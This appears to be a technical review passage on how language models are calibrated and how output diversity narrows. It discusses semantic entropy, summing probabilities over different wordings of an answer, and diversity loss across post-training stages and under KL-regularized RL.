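Tasks with a known list of valid outputs can be scored without a judge. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, a cutoff that kept exactly as many tokens as there were valid ones achieved perfect validity and diversity at a suitable temperature. This means the model had ranked the valid tokens first, and ordinary cutoffs failed only because they kept too many or too few tokens. When models had to produce random digits with a constraint on their sum, even the exact cutoff did not achieve perfect validity and diversity, which suggests that the models ranked some invalid tokens above valid ones.

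### How the losses compound

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that strict cutoffs lose valid outputs exponentially. Their proof uses the fact that the precision of a whole output is the product of the average precisions at each step, and the same holds for recall. If 90% of outputs must be valid, all the steps together can lose only 10% of precision. Suppose an output has 20 difficult positions, where keeping the loss of precision below 2% means excluding at least 10% of the valid continuations. At most five of these positions can lose 2% or more, because 0.98⁵ is about 0.90. The other 15 each exclude at least 10% of the valid continuations, so at most 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, of the valid outputs remain reachable.

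The theorem does not establish how many such positions real text contains, and the trees cover only three steps. The theorem also defines precision as if the model chose among the kept tokens with equal probability. Real samplers pick likely tokens more often, so keeping an unlikely invalid token reduces precision much less in practice.

A second theorem, about the shape of the distribution, assumes that the valid tokens all rank first and that probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next. With two valid tokens per step and at most 1% of probability on invalid ones, that factor can be at most 0.1, so the valid tokens split no more evenly than about 0.91 to 0.09. Ten such steps limit diversity to about 2%. The result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant factor, which rules out a model that gives the two valid tokens 0.495 each and loses no diversity.

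### Whether valid outputs deserve equal weight

A split of 0.91 to 0.09 can be correct. Translators of the shop sentence begin with "The" 90% of the time and "Today" 10% of the time. If a text had ten such independent choices, a model that matched the translators' frequencies exactly would have a diversity of only 2.5%.

The diversity score's equal weights suit requests for random digits and states, but some requests specify unequal weights. Jang and colleagues asked for five outputs with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. A model that chose evenly among the five would have a perfect diversity score but a total variation distance of 0.30 from the requested distribution.

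The diversity score also depends on how many rare outputs count as valid. If a hundred more translations of the shop sentence were acceptable but almost never used, the score of a model that matched the translators would fall from 0.90 to about 0.03.

Unlike validity and order calibration, recall depends on these weights, because it counts an obscure continuation as much as a common one. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes learning which outputs are valid from learning how much probability each should have. For translation or summarization, one can keep the validity measure and compare the model's distribution over valid outputs with how often people produce each one, instead of with equal weights.

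| Measure | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision ratio with exact matches | Short outputs and several human responses per input | Too much or too little repetition | Errors that cancel, wrong choice of outputs, rare outputs |
| Collision ratio with a similarity score | Several human and model outputs per input, and a suitable score | Too much or too little variety in the feature scored | Variety in other features, and whether outputs are valid |
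| Total variation distance | Many human responses per input, with few possible answers | Wrong probabilities, even when the collision ratio is 1 | Whether the spread is too narrow or too wide |
| Validity and diversity | A complete list of valid outputs and their model probabilities | Probability on invalid outputs, uneven weights on valid ones | Whether people's weights are uneven too |
| Precision and recall | Next-token rankings and a reliable judge of validity | Valid tokens ranked below invalid ones | How much probability the misranked tokens have |

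## Adding up different wordings of the same answer

When a question has one right answer, it usually matters more whether a model gets it right than which words it uses. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and it has these probabilities:

| Output | Probability | Total for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.30 | Paris: 0.75 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.25 | |
| "The capital is Paris" | 0.20 | |
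| "Lyon" | 0.25 | Lyon: 0.25 |

The most likely string has a probability of 0.30, but the most likely answer, summed over its wordings, has 0.75. If the model is right on 75% of the questions where its top answer has a total of 0.75, those totals are well calibrated. Someone who looked only at the top string would think the model was underconfident by 0.45.

Nobody can list every wording of an answer, so researchers estimate the totals by sampling:

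1. Draw many outputs for the same question at temperature 1.
2. Group the outputs by meaning.
3. Take the share of outputs in the largest group as the model's confidence.
4. Check whether that group's answer is right, and compare confidence with accuracy over many questions.

Small samples exaggerate confidence, because the largest group is often overrepresented by chance. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5, the larger group contains on average 62% of the outputs with ten samples and 56% with fifty. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore look overconfident on such questions.

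### Competition between wordings

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Surface Form Competition*. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions by choosing the option with the highest probability. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". But it gave "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada", even though this rare wording also names the right country.

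Their correction divides each option's probability by its probability after a generic lead-in, such as "the answer is:":

$$\mathrm{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here x is the question and x_domain is the lead-in. A rare wording has a small denominator, which compensates for its rarity. With the largest GPT-3, the correction raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on a set of common-sense questions but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. The score can exceed 1, so it helps to rank options but does not estimate an answer's total probability.

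To test whether competition between wordings caused the errors, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a set of questions about causes and effects. Each option became part of the prompt, and the model scored the same sentence after every option, so no wordings could compete. They concluded that competition was the main reason plain probabilities had low accuracy. Their results support this only weakly, because reversing the questions raised that accuracy for four of the eight models and lowered it for three, with an average gain of less than one percentage point.

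Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out how much competition is possible. Let L be the listed options and G_ℓ the set of all strings that mean the same as option ℓ. The probability that other wordings take from the options is

$$\sum_{\ell \in L}\bigl(P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x)\bigr) \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{\ell \in L} P(\ell \mid x).$$

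The right-hand side is the probability left over for unlisted strings. If it is smaller than the gap between the two leading options, adding other wordings cannot change the model's choice. With options at 0.55 and 0.35, for example, the leftover 0.10 could raise the second option to at most 0.45. If the options in the capital question were "Paris" and "Lyon", the leftover would be 0.45 and the gap only 0.05, so other wordings could change the choice.

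When Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the options in the prompt and added two worked examples, competition between wordings could have changed at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' choices on each of three datasets. But raising the options' total probability did not always raise accuracy, and for two base models accuracy fell substantially. A change in accuracy is therefore poor evidence of how much probability goes to other wordings.

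Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, added up the wordings directly. They translated each candidate answer into German and back to get paraphrases, kept five, and summed their probabilities:

$$P(Y) = \sum_{Q \in \mathrm{para}(Y)} P(Q \mid X)$$

They then rescaled the sums so that the candidates' probabilities added up to 1. In one example, the listed answer "devoted" has a probability of 0.04 and its paraphrase "dedicated" has 0.94. Two other paraphrases have 0.11 and 0.39. The four values add up to 1.48, so they cannot be the raw probabilities of four different outputs. Each is probably measured relative to the competing options.

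Summing the probabilities of different wordings slightly reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a question-answering model with three billion parameters, from 0.057 to 0.051 on one group of multiple-choice datasets and from 0.144 to 0.122 on a harder set. It made no difference when the answer was a phrase from a given passage. The prompts for the multiple-choice questions already listed the options, which probably left little probability for other wordings. Jiang and colleagues excluded free-form answers, where summing should matter more, because they had no reliable way to judge whether a paraphrase was correct.

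### Semantic entropy

Instead of generating paraphrases with a second system, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, grouped the model's own samples. They define the probability of a meaning c as the sum over all the strings s that express it, and semantic entropy as the entropy of these sums:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\log P(c \mid x)$$

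In the capital example, the entropy over strings is 1.38 and the semantic entropy is 0.56. The difference is uncertainty about wording.

Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, meaning that each follows from the other given the question. For example, "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?", although "Paris" alone is not a statement. A small classifier called DeBERTa judged entailment in both directions. On 300 outputs the researchers labelled by hand, its groupings were 92.7% accurate for one dataset and 95.5% for another.

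When a model with 30 billion parameters answered trivia questions ten times each, its answers had an average of 3.9 distinct meanings for questions it got wrong and 1.9 for those it got right.

Kuhn and colleagues estimated semantic entropy from samples with a flawed formula that averages −log P over the groups with equal weights. In the capital example, this gives 0.84 instead of 0.56. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) weights each group by its probability instead. It also introduces a discrete version for models whose probabilities are unavailable, in which a group's probability is its share of the samples.

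Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well as the original.

These results show that semantic entropy helps separate right answers from wrong ones, but not that the probabilities are calibrated. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Kuhn and colleagues chose AUROC partly because measuring calibration would require the total probability of every way to phrase the correct answer, which they considered intractable. The main version of semantic entropy used by Farquhar and colleagues also does not use true probabilities,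 because it averages log probabilities over tokens before adding up the wordings of each answer. Using the share of samples that give each answer avoids this problem, and later studies of calibration do this.

Semantic entropy also misses consistent errors. A model that answers "Lyon" every time has a semantic entropy of zero.

### Where grouping fails

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of grouping error. Splitting one answer into several groups lowers the measured confidence, while merging different answers raises it. If a classifier put "The capital is Paris" in a group of its own, the confidence in Paris would fall from 0.75 to 0.55. The same paper cites an accuracy of about 94% for language models that group short factual answers, with most errors coming from long-winded refusals.

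Partial answers are a common cause of splitting. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The year alone does not entail the full date, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable. Whether the split is right depends on how precise an answer the user needs.

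Extra detail causes the same failure. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), several samples correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital but added invented facts about it. The short answer did not entail those facts, so semantic entropy rose almost to its maximum even though the samples agreed on the capital. Extracting a short answer before grouping solved the problem. Adding "Question:" and "Answer:" labels to the classifier's input also made it miss entailment between nearly identical answers.

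Answers can sometimes be grouped in several defensible ways, as *Calibrated?* (2026) acknowledges for medical answers. Its instructions group answers that recommend the same drug or class of drug and separate answers that recommend different drugs, so two different drugs from the same class fit both rules. In such cases, a low calibration error is hard to interpret unless the error stays low under each reasonable grouping.

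Long texts are harder still, since two biographies can agree on some facts and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies written by GPT-4 into individual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim. With this method, differences in which facts a biography mentions don't count as uncertainty about the facts. But it scores each claim and doesn't give a probability for the whole biography. It also requires more judgements, and *SeSE* (2025) reports that DeBERTa performs poorly at judging whether a long response entails a short claim.

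*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers whose embeddings are close together, instead of checking for entailment. Closeness is only a proxy for having the same meaning, as *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out. For example, "in 1998" and "in 1999" are similar phrases but give different years.

### Calibration relative to a grouping

Nakkiran and colleagues make the choice of grouping part of the definition. Let B be any function that assigns each output z for an input x to one of a finite number of groups. The probability of group k is

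$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

Write k* for the most likely group and y for the reference. The model is B-confidence-calibrated if, for every confidence level c,

$$\Pr\bigl[B(x,y) = k^* \;\big|\; \pi_x(k^*) = c\bigr] = c.$$

This tests the top string if B puts every string in its own group and semantic calibration if B groups strings by meaning, and a model can pass either test while failing the other.

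They then prove that a model is B-confidence-calibrated exactly when a certain kind of adjustment cannot lower its expected cross-entropy loss. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every string in the top group by a factor e^τ, where τ depends only on the model's confidence in that group, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Take the questions where the confidence is c, and let a be the share of them where the top group is right. The adjustment changes the average loss on those questions by

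$$\Delta(\tau) = \log\bigl(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\bigr) - a\,\tau.$$

The slope of the loss at τ = 0 is c − a, where c is confidence and a is accuracy. If confidence exceeds accuracy, a small negative τ lowers the loss, and if accuracy exceeds confidence, a small positive τ does. If the two are equal, no adjustment helps, because the loss is convex in τ and therefore lowest at τ = 0.

Suppose the model in the capital example has a confidence of 0.75 on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. The best adjustment halves the probability of every wording of the top answer and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The three wordings of "Paris" go from 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 to 0.24, 0.20 and 0.16, a total of 0.60, and "Lyon" rises to 0.40. The expected loss falls by 0.054 per question.

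This equivalence holds for any model, but it does not show that training finds such improvements. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves no improvement that would have been easy to learn. This is plausible, and they cite an earlier theorem that partly supports it, but they do not prove it. It remains to ask when the adjustment is easy to learn for a model that writes one token at a time. For a fixed question, the adjusted probability of the next token zᵢ is

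$$\tilde p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl(1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g_i\bigr),$$

where gᵢ is the probability that an output beginning with the tokens up to zᵢ will end up in the top group. The model therefore needs two quantities: its overall confidence before it writes anything, which determines τ, and gᵢ at each step. To make "Paris" less likely as an answer, it must also lower the probability of opening with "It's", to the extent that this opening leads to Paris. If the two quantities are available inside the network, a small additional computation is enough.

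Three predictions follow. Base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly, because they can often estimate which answer they will give before generating its wording. Reward-based or preference tuning can break this calibration, because the argument assumes training with cross-entropy loss. Step-by-step reasoning can also break it, because the final answer often depends on reasoning that the model has not yet written.

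### Testing the predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets, two of maths problems and two of factual questions. Every prompt contained five worked examples in one of three styles: a short phrase, a full sentence or, for maths, step-by-step reasoning. They drew 50 outputs per question at temperature 1. For most maths outputs, software extracted the final answers and compared them. For factual questions, another language model extracted short answers where necessary and grouped them by meaning.

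Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

Reasoning made base models underconfident on maths. On the easier problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often made up well under 100% of the samples. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the easier problems and overconfident on the harder set. The theory explains why calibration can fail in these cases, but not why the failure is overconfidence or underconfidence.

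To separate the effects of different kinds of tuning, they compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version also tuned with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. This fits the prediction, since supervised fine-tuning also uses cross-entropy, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

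*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) adds some support, using a different measure of confidence. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, gave an ECE of 0.034. Further reinforcement learning on the same data gave 0.135. Supervised training may therefore repair calibration that earlier tuning has damaged.

In the most direct test of the mechanism, Nakkiran and colleagues used five Qwen2.5 base models and the easier maths problems. For each model and answer style, they trained a small add-on to predict the model's own distribution of final answers from the question alone, whether or not those answers were correct. Where the add-on predicted the distribution well, the original model was also well calibrated. This correlation is only suggestive, because there were just 15 combinations of model and answer style, and most of the poor predictions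 came from step-by-step reasoning, which differs from direct answers in other ways.

The theory predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training data, so a model could be poorly calibrated on a test built from common misconceptions. The model must also have a low loss on new data, not just on the training set. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that image classifiers are often overconfident because developers may continue training them after the loss on new data has begun to rise. Repeated passes over a small set of single references could make a language model overconfident too.

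### Right about meanings, wrong about strings

The adjustment in the proof multiplies the probability of every wording of an answer by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. In the capital example, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 are in the same ratio as 0.24, 0.20 and 0.16. A model can therefore be semantically calibrated regardless of how it divides an answer's probability among the different wordings.

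Cross-entropy loss does penalize wrong proportions, but in a separate term. For a target distribution p and a model q, the KL divergence splits into

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}(p_B \,\|\, q_B) + \sum_k p_B(k)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid k) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid k)\bigr),$$

where p_B and q_B are the distributions over answers, and p(·|k) and q(·|k) are those over the wordings of answer k. Suppose the target probabilities in the capital example are 0.60 for "Paris", 0.10 for "It's Paris", 0.05 for "The capital is Paris" and 0.25 for "Lyon". The model matches the answers exactly, so the first term is zero. The second is 0.25, and the total variation distance between the two distributions over strings is 0.30.

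Training on single outputs can easily produce this combination. Every reference that means "Paris" is evidence for the answer, but there is much less evidence about each wording. Errors among the wordings also cancel when their probabilities are added. If a model's probability for "Paris" is too high and its probability for "It's Paris" is too low by the same amount, the total is unaffected. The experiments are consistent with this, since switching from phrases to full sentences changed the wording of nearly every answer but left base models calibrated.

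Semantic calibration is thus weaker than distributional calibration. All four translations in the shop example mean the same thing, so they form one group with a probability of 1, and a semantic test cannot detect whether their individual probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The test can also miss probability that the language model wrongly gives to clumsy near-copies such as "The shop is closed to today", if the grouping model treats them as paraphrases. So base models can have good semantic calibration and still underestimate the probability of valid sentences, as language models have been found to do in artificial languages.

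### When the valid outputs differ in meaning

Grouping does not solve the problem for summaries like those of the bridge closure, which can differ in content and still be accurate. A summarizer that splits its probability among ten such summaries would have low confidence in its top group, even though all ten are good.

Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, propose scores that do not depend on a single favourite. They use beam search to find the model's 100 most likely outputs and sort them by probability. One score is the ratio between the first and the k-th:

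$$\mathrm{Ratio}(x) = \frac{p(y^{(1)} \mid x)}{p(y^{(k)} \mid x)}$$

A model that closely matches the translators of the shop sentence might give its top translation a probability of only 0.4, but if its fifth most likely string has a probability of 0.001, the ratio for k = 5 is about 400. A model that gives its first string 0.020 and its fifth 0.015 has a ratio of 1.3. The value of k should exceed the number of good outputs, because for k = 2 the model that matches the translators also has a ratio of only 1.3. Flores and colleagues choose k on separate validation data, and translation and summarization mostly needed larger values than question answering.

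The second score, tail thinness, is calculated by rescaling the 100 probabilities to add up to 1 and summing their squares. This gives the collision probability of the rescaled distribution. It only partly solves the problem, because it is 1 if a single output has all the probability but 0.25 if four equally good outputs share it equally.

They fine-tuned two small models, BART and Flan-T5, and measured the rank correlation between each score and the quality of the top output. For BART on German–English translation, both scores had a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.51 for the best of seven older measures. For Flan-T5 on the same task, the correlations were only about 0.2, compared with 0.46. For BART on a standard set of news summaries, they were about 0.10, compared with 0.30 for an older measure. The cap of 100 outputs may be too low for summaries, which can have far more good versions.

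These scores can rank outputs for review, but they are not probabilities of being right, so they cannot be calibrated the way a rain forecast can. They also depend on the model's ability to tell good outputs from bad. In some Filipino translations, Flan-T5 got key terms wrong but still had a high score.

The best score can also change during fine-tuning. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 scores on six models and three datasets. In one case, a ratio of beam probabilities worked well in the first few passes over the data, but a sum of beam probabilities worked better later. Between the first and final passes, results worsened in 110 of the 216 combinations of score, model and dataset, about what chance would produce, and only two of those declines were statistically significant. A score chosen before fine-tuning therefore needs another check afterwards. For short factual answers,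 summed probabilities remain easier to interpret. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that fitting a single temperature improves the calibration of these summed probabilities.

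## Finding out whether single references are the cause

A model that keeps producing the same few outputs may have learned to do so from single references, but there are other possible causes. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model on scores for its own outputs, can concentrate probability on the highest-scoring outputs. The training targets may be too alike, especially if they came from one or two other models. A decoder that favours likely outputs can also hide variety that the model still has. Noisy references, such as "translations" that copy the source, instead lead the model to put probability on bad outputs, which can look like leakage.

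Four checks help separate these causes. Only the last tests the effect of single references directly, but it requires new training runs, so it makes sense to do the others first.

### Step one: score four outputs for each input

One test is to compute the log probability of four outputs for each of several hundred training inputs, before fine-tuning and after every pass through the data. The four outputs are the training target, a paraphrase of it, a valid output that someone else wrote independently, and a corrupted version of the target. The numbers below are invented to show what memorization might look like for the shop sentence if the training target is B, "The store is closed today".

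| Invented log probabilities | Target (B) | Paraphrase (A) | Held-out valid output (D) | Corrupted: "The store is closed to today" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | −1.2 | −0.9 | −2.3 | Extremely low |
| Before fine-tuning | −1.9 | −1.6 | −3.0 | −6.2 |
| After 1 pass | −1.3 | −1.0 | −2.5 | −7.6 |
| After 3 passes | −0.7 | −1.5 | −3.2 | −7.9 |
| After 10 passes | −0.1 | −3.0 | −4.6 | −8.3 |

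During the first pass, all three valid translations gain probability and the corrupted one loses it, so the model is learning the task. After that, B keeps gaining probability while A and D lose it. By the tenth pass, B has a probability of 0.90, three times the correct value.

With real data the correct values are unknown, but the held-out output can be used in their place. If the target and the held-out output are both random draws from the same group of writers, a calibrated model gives them the same log probability on average over many inputs. A gap that appears during fine-tuning therefore measures overconfidence in the training targets. A gap before fine-tuning suggests that the writers differed or that the targets were already in the pretraining data. The paraphrase is not a random draw, so only the change in its log probability over time is informative.

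Other patterns point to other causes:

- If the target and its paraphrase gain probability while the held-out output loses it, the model may have learned a narrow style. For the bridge closure, this could happen if nearly every training summary led with the event and the held-out one led with the cost. The same preference should then appear on inputs outside the training set, where the model has no target to memorize.
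- If the corrupted output gains probability, search the training data for the same fault. Finding it there points to noisy references, and not finding it points to leakage.
- If one wording dominates before fine-tuning starts, the cause lies in an earlier training stage.
- If the log probabilities look reasonable but the outputs are repetitive, suspect the decoder.

### Step two: sample without the decoder's help

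One test is to draw a set of outputs at temperature 1 with no truncation and a second set with the settings used in practice, then compute the collision ratio for each. If only the second set is too narrow, the decoding settings are the cause and retraining is unnecessary.

The difference can be large even for a perfect model. Suppose a model matches the translators of the shop sentence exactly, and someone samples from it at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. The lower temperature raises the probability of "The" as the first word from 0.90 to 0.975. This exceeds 0.95, so top-p discards "Today" and translation D never appears. A, B and C then have probabilities of 0.58, 0.24 and 0.18, which gives a collision ratio of 1.42.

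### Step three: compare the training stages

Developers usually follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and RL, together called post-training. Comparing the checkpoints saved after each stage shows where variety disappears.

In an early comparison of this kind, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted accuracy against the probability that GPT-4 gave to each answer letter on a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The two were close for the pretrained model, but post-training made calibration significantly worse. Competition between wordings cannot explain the change, because the answers were single letters. The report compared the model only before and after post-training, so it could not identify which stage was responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues later compared three versions of Mistral-7B, and their results pointed to preference tuning rather than supervised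 fine-tuning.

Those results concern correctness. For variety, the most detailed comparison comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released the checkpoints from every stage. The 13 models, each with seven billion parameters, consist of one base model and three lineages:

- **Think** (three models) learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then went through direct preference optimization (DPO) and RL.
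- **Instruct** (three models) went through the same kinds of stages, but its supervised data came from more sources and had no reasoning traces. Its fine-tuning started from the Think model that had just finished supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model.
- **RL-Zero** (six models) went straight from the base model to RL, with different rewards for different versions.

The 15 tasks covered summarization, code, reasoning, instruction following, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. Each model wrote 16 outputs per prompt, for 500 prompts in most tasks. The researchers removed any reasoning from the outputs and measured the variety of the final answers by distinct word sequences, average distance between embeddings, how far the outputs contradicted rather than entailed each other, and the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different outputs. The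 table uses embedding distance, averaged over the tasks.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Share of base diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 points | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective outputs for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. But the variety of word sequences stayed stable or rose. On story prompts, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The outputs had similar content but varied wording, which one would not expect if the models were reproducing memorized wordings. Part of the rise may come from the base model repeating phrases within a story, which also lowers the word-sequence score. The contradiction measure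 fell on most tasks, though less sharply, and Think's answers on contested topics still contradicted one another.

Supervised fine-tuning seems to be the main cause of the lost diversity in Think, but it had the opposite effect in Instruct. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, and its own supervised stage raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since two related teachers write similar answers while broader sources preserve more variety. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in format and content, and retraining an already narrow model might restore some variety by itself. Both lineages ended at similar levels, so the data seem to have affected when the variety disappeared more than how much was left.

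The pattern of losses across tasks is also evidence against memorization of particular targets. The supervised data for Think overlapped noticeably with six of the test sets. The published losses average 57% for those six tasks and 66% for the nine with little overlap. The tasks differ in other ways, but the narrowing extends to inputs the model did not train on.

For summarization, the training stage at which diversity fell depended strongly on the model lineage. On one set of news summaries, supervised fine-tuning removed 70% of the base model's diversity in the Think lineage but only 20% in the Instruct lineage, where DPO removed another 53%.

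Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. By their own figures, this increased diversity in summarization, although they concluded that it recovered none. In the final Think model, embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on one summarization task, from 0.09 to 0.22 on another and from 0.09 to 0.17 on the third. A judge model also picked these summaries over the references less often, so some of the added variety probably came from bad summaries. On most other tasks the change was small.

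The percentages reflect both the model and the sampling settings, since the researchers used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Low temperatures exaggerate differences between stages. At 0.6, a 50/50 choice stays the same, but an 80/20 choice becomes 91/9. The researchers also tested the base model at its recommended settings and found that its average embedding distance was about 14% higher. However, those settings also exclude unlikely tokens, and they did not repeat the test for later stages.

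The other limitation is that the base model is not the target distribution, because some of its variety consists of mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers estimated that the share of the lost diversity also missing among correct outputs was 83% for instruction following, 57% to 64% for maths, 38% for one set of programming problems and under 10% for another. The study shows that the models became narrower, but it has no human outputs to show whether they became narrower than people.

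### How preference tuning and RL narrow the distribution

RL for language models often maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model at the start of the stage:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution has a known form:

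$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The ratio of two outputs' probabilities is therefore their ratio under the reference model multiplied by e^(reward difference/β). *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that common settings lead to a concentrated distribution even if training works perfectly. With a β of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an output's probability relative to its rival's by about 10⁴³.

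Suppose the reference model matches the translators of the shop sentence and the reward for D is 0.1 higher than for the others. The best distribution gives D a probability of 0.23 if β is 0.1, and 0.9996 if β is 0.01. More training data would not help, because the concentrated distribution is optimal under the objective.

A reward can also sharpen the distribution without favouring an unusual output. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that annotators prefer conventional responses even when the alternatives are equally correct. If this preference adds α log π_ref(y) to the reward, and all else is equal, the optimal distribution is proportional to π_ref raised to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, the probabilities of the shop translations change from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. DPO has the same kind of optimum, so the same argument applies. This narrowing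 persists as the dataset grows, unlike the narrowing caused by estimating probabilities from too little data.

If all correct outputs get the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the ratios between their probabilities under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues treat this as a defect because they want every good output to be about equally likely. But it helps when the goal is to match human frequencies and the reference model is calibrated, because RL then removes bad outputs and leaves the rest in proportion. If the reference model is overcommitted to some correct outputs, the trained model will be too.

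Training can produce less varied answers than the optimum would. The researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-3B equally for writing 1 or 2. All but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. The optimum would have kept both answers unless the original preference was extreme, so the training process probably added to the collapse.

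Some accounts explain the difference between training stages by the direction of the KL divergence. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), supervised fine-tuning minimizes the divergence from the target to the model, which encourages the model to cover all likely outputs, while RL minimizes the reverse, which allows it to settle on a few. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition holds only when the model is too inflexible to match its target. A flexible model can match a varied target by minimizing either divergence, so the shape of the target matters more than the direction.

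In principle, removing the KL penalty does not solve mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the expected reward itself, and the penalty only counteracts that pressure. Yet the RL stages of Olmo 3 had no KL penalty and changed diversity little, perhaps because training stopped far from the optimum. The RL-Zero models answered 50% to 61% of grade-school maths problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model, so RL had hardly changed their accuracy on that task.

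A drop in variety can also appear as a drop in success over repeated attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes this as a frequent result of RL with automatically checked answers, even when single-attempt accuracy improves.

### Step four: vary the number of outputs per input

The direct test is to train copies of the same checkpoint on datasets that differ in how many outputs each input has. To keep the number of training pairs at 12,000, one copy could train on 12,000 inputs with one output each and another on 3,000 inputs with four outputs each. Each copy makes one pass through its data. The same writers should produce the outputs for both datasets, and the single outputs should be chosen at random, because picking the best one would change the target distribution.

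This comparison also changes the number of inputs. A third copy can therefore train on the same 3,000 inputs, with one output each, for four passes. It gets the same number of updates as the other copies, but trains on each target four times.

All three copies then need the step-one comparison on their training inputs and a test on new inputs that each have several human outputs. If only the third copy is too narrow, repetition is the problem, and one output per input is enough when the inputs are varied. If the copy with four outputs per input does better than the other two, single references are the cause. If all three are equally narrow, the cause is more likely the starting checkpoint or the writers, and repeating the test with outputs from different writers would show which. Experiments that vary the number of outputs have produced mixed gains, partly because many of them also change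 the amount of data.

### How much of the narrowing single references explain

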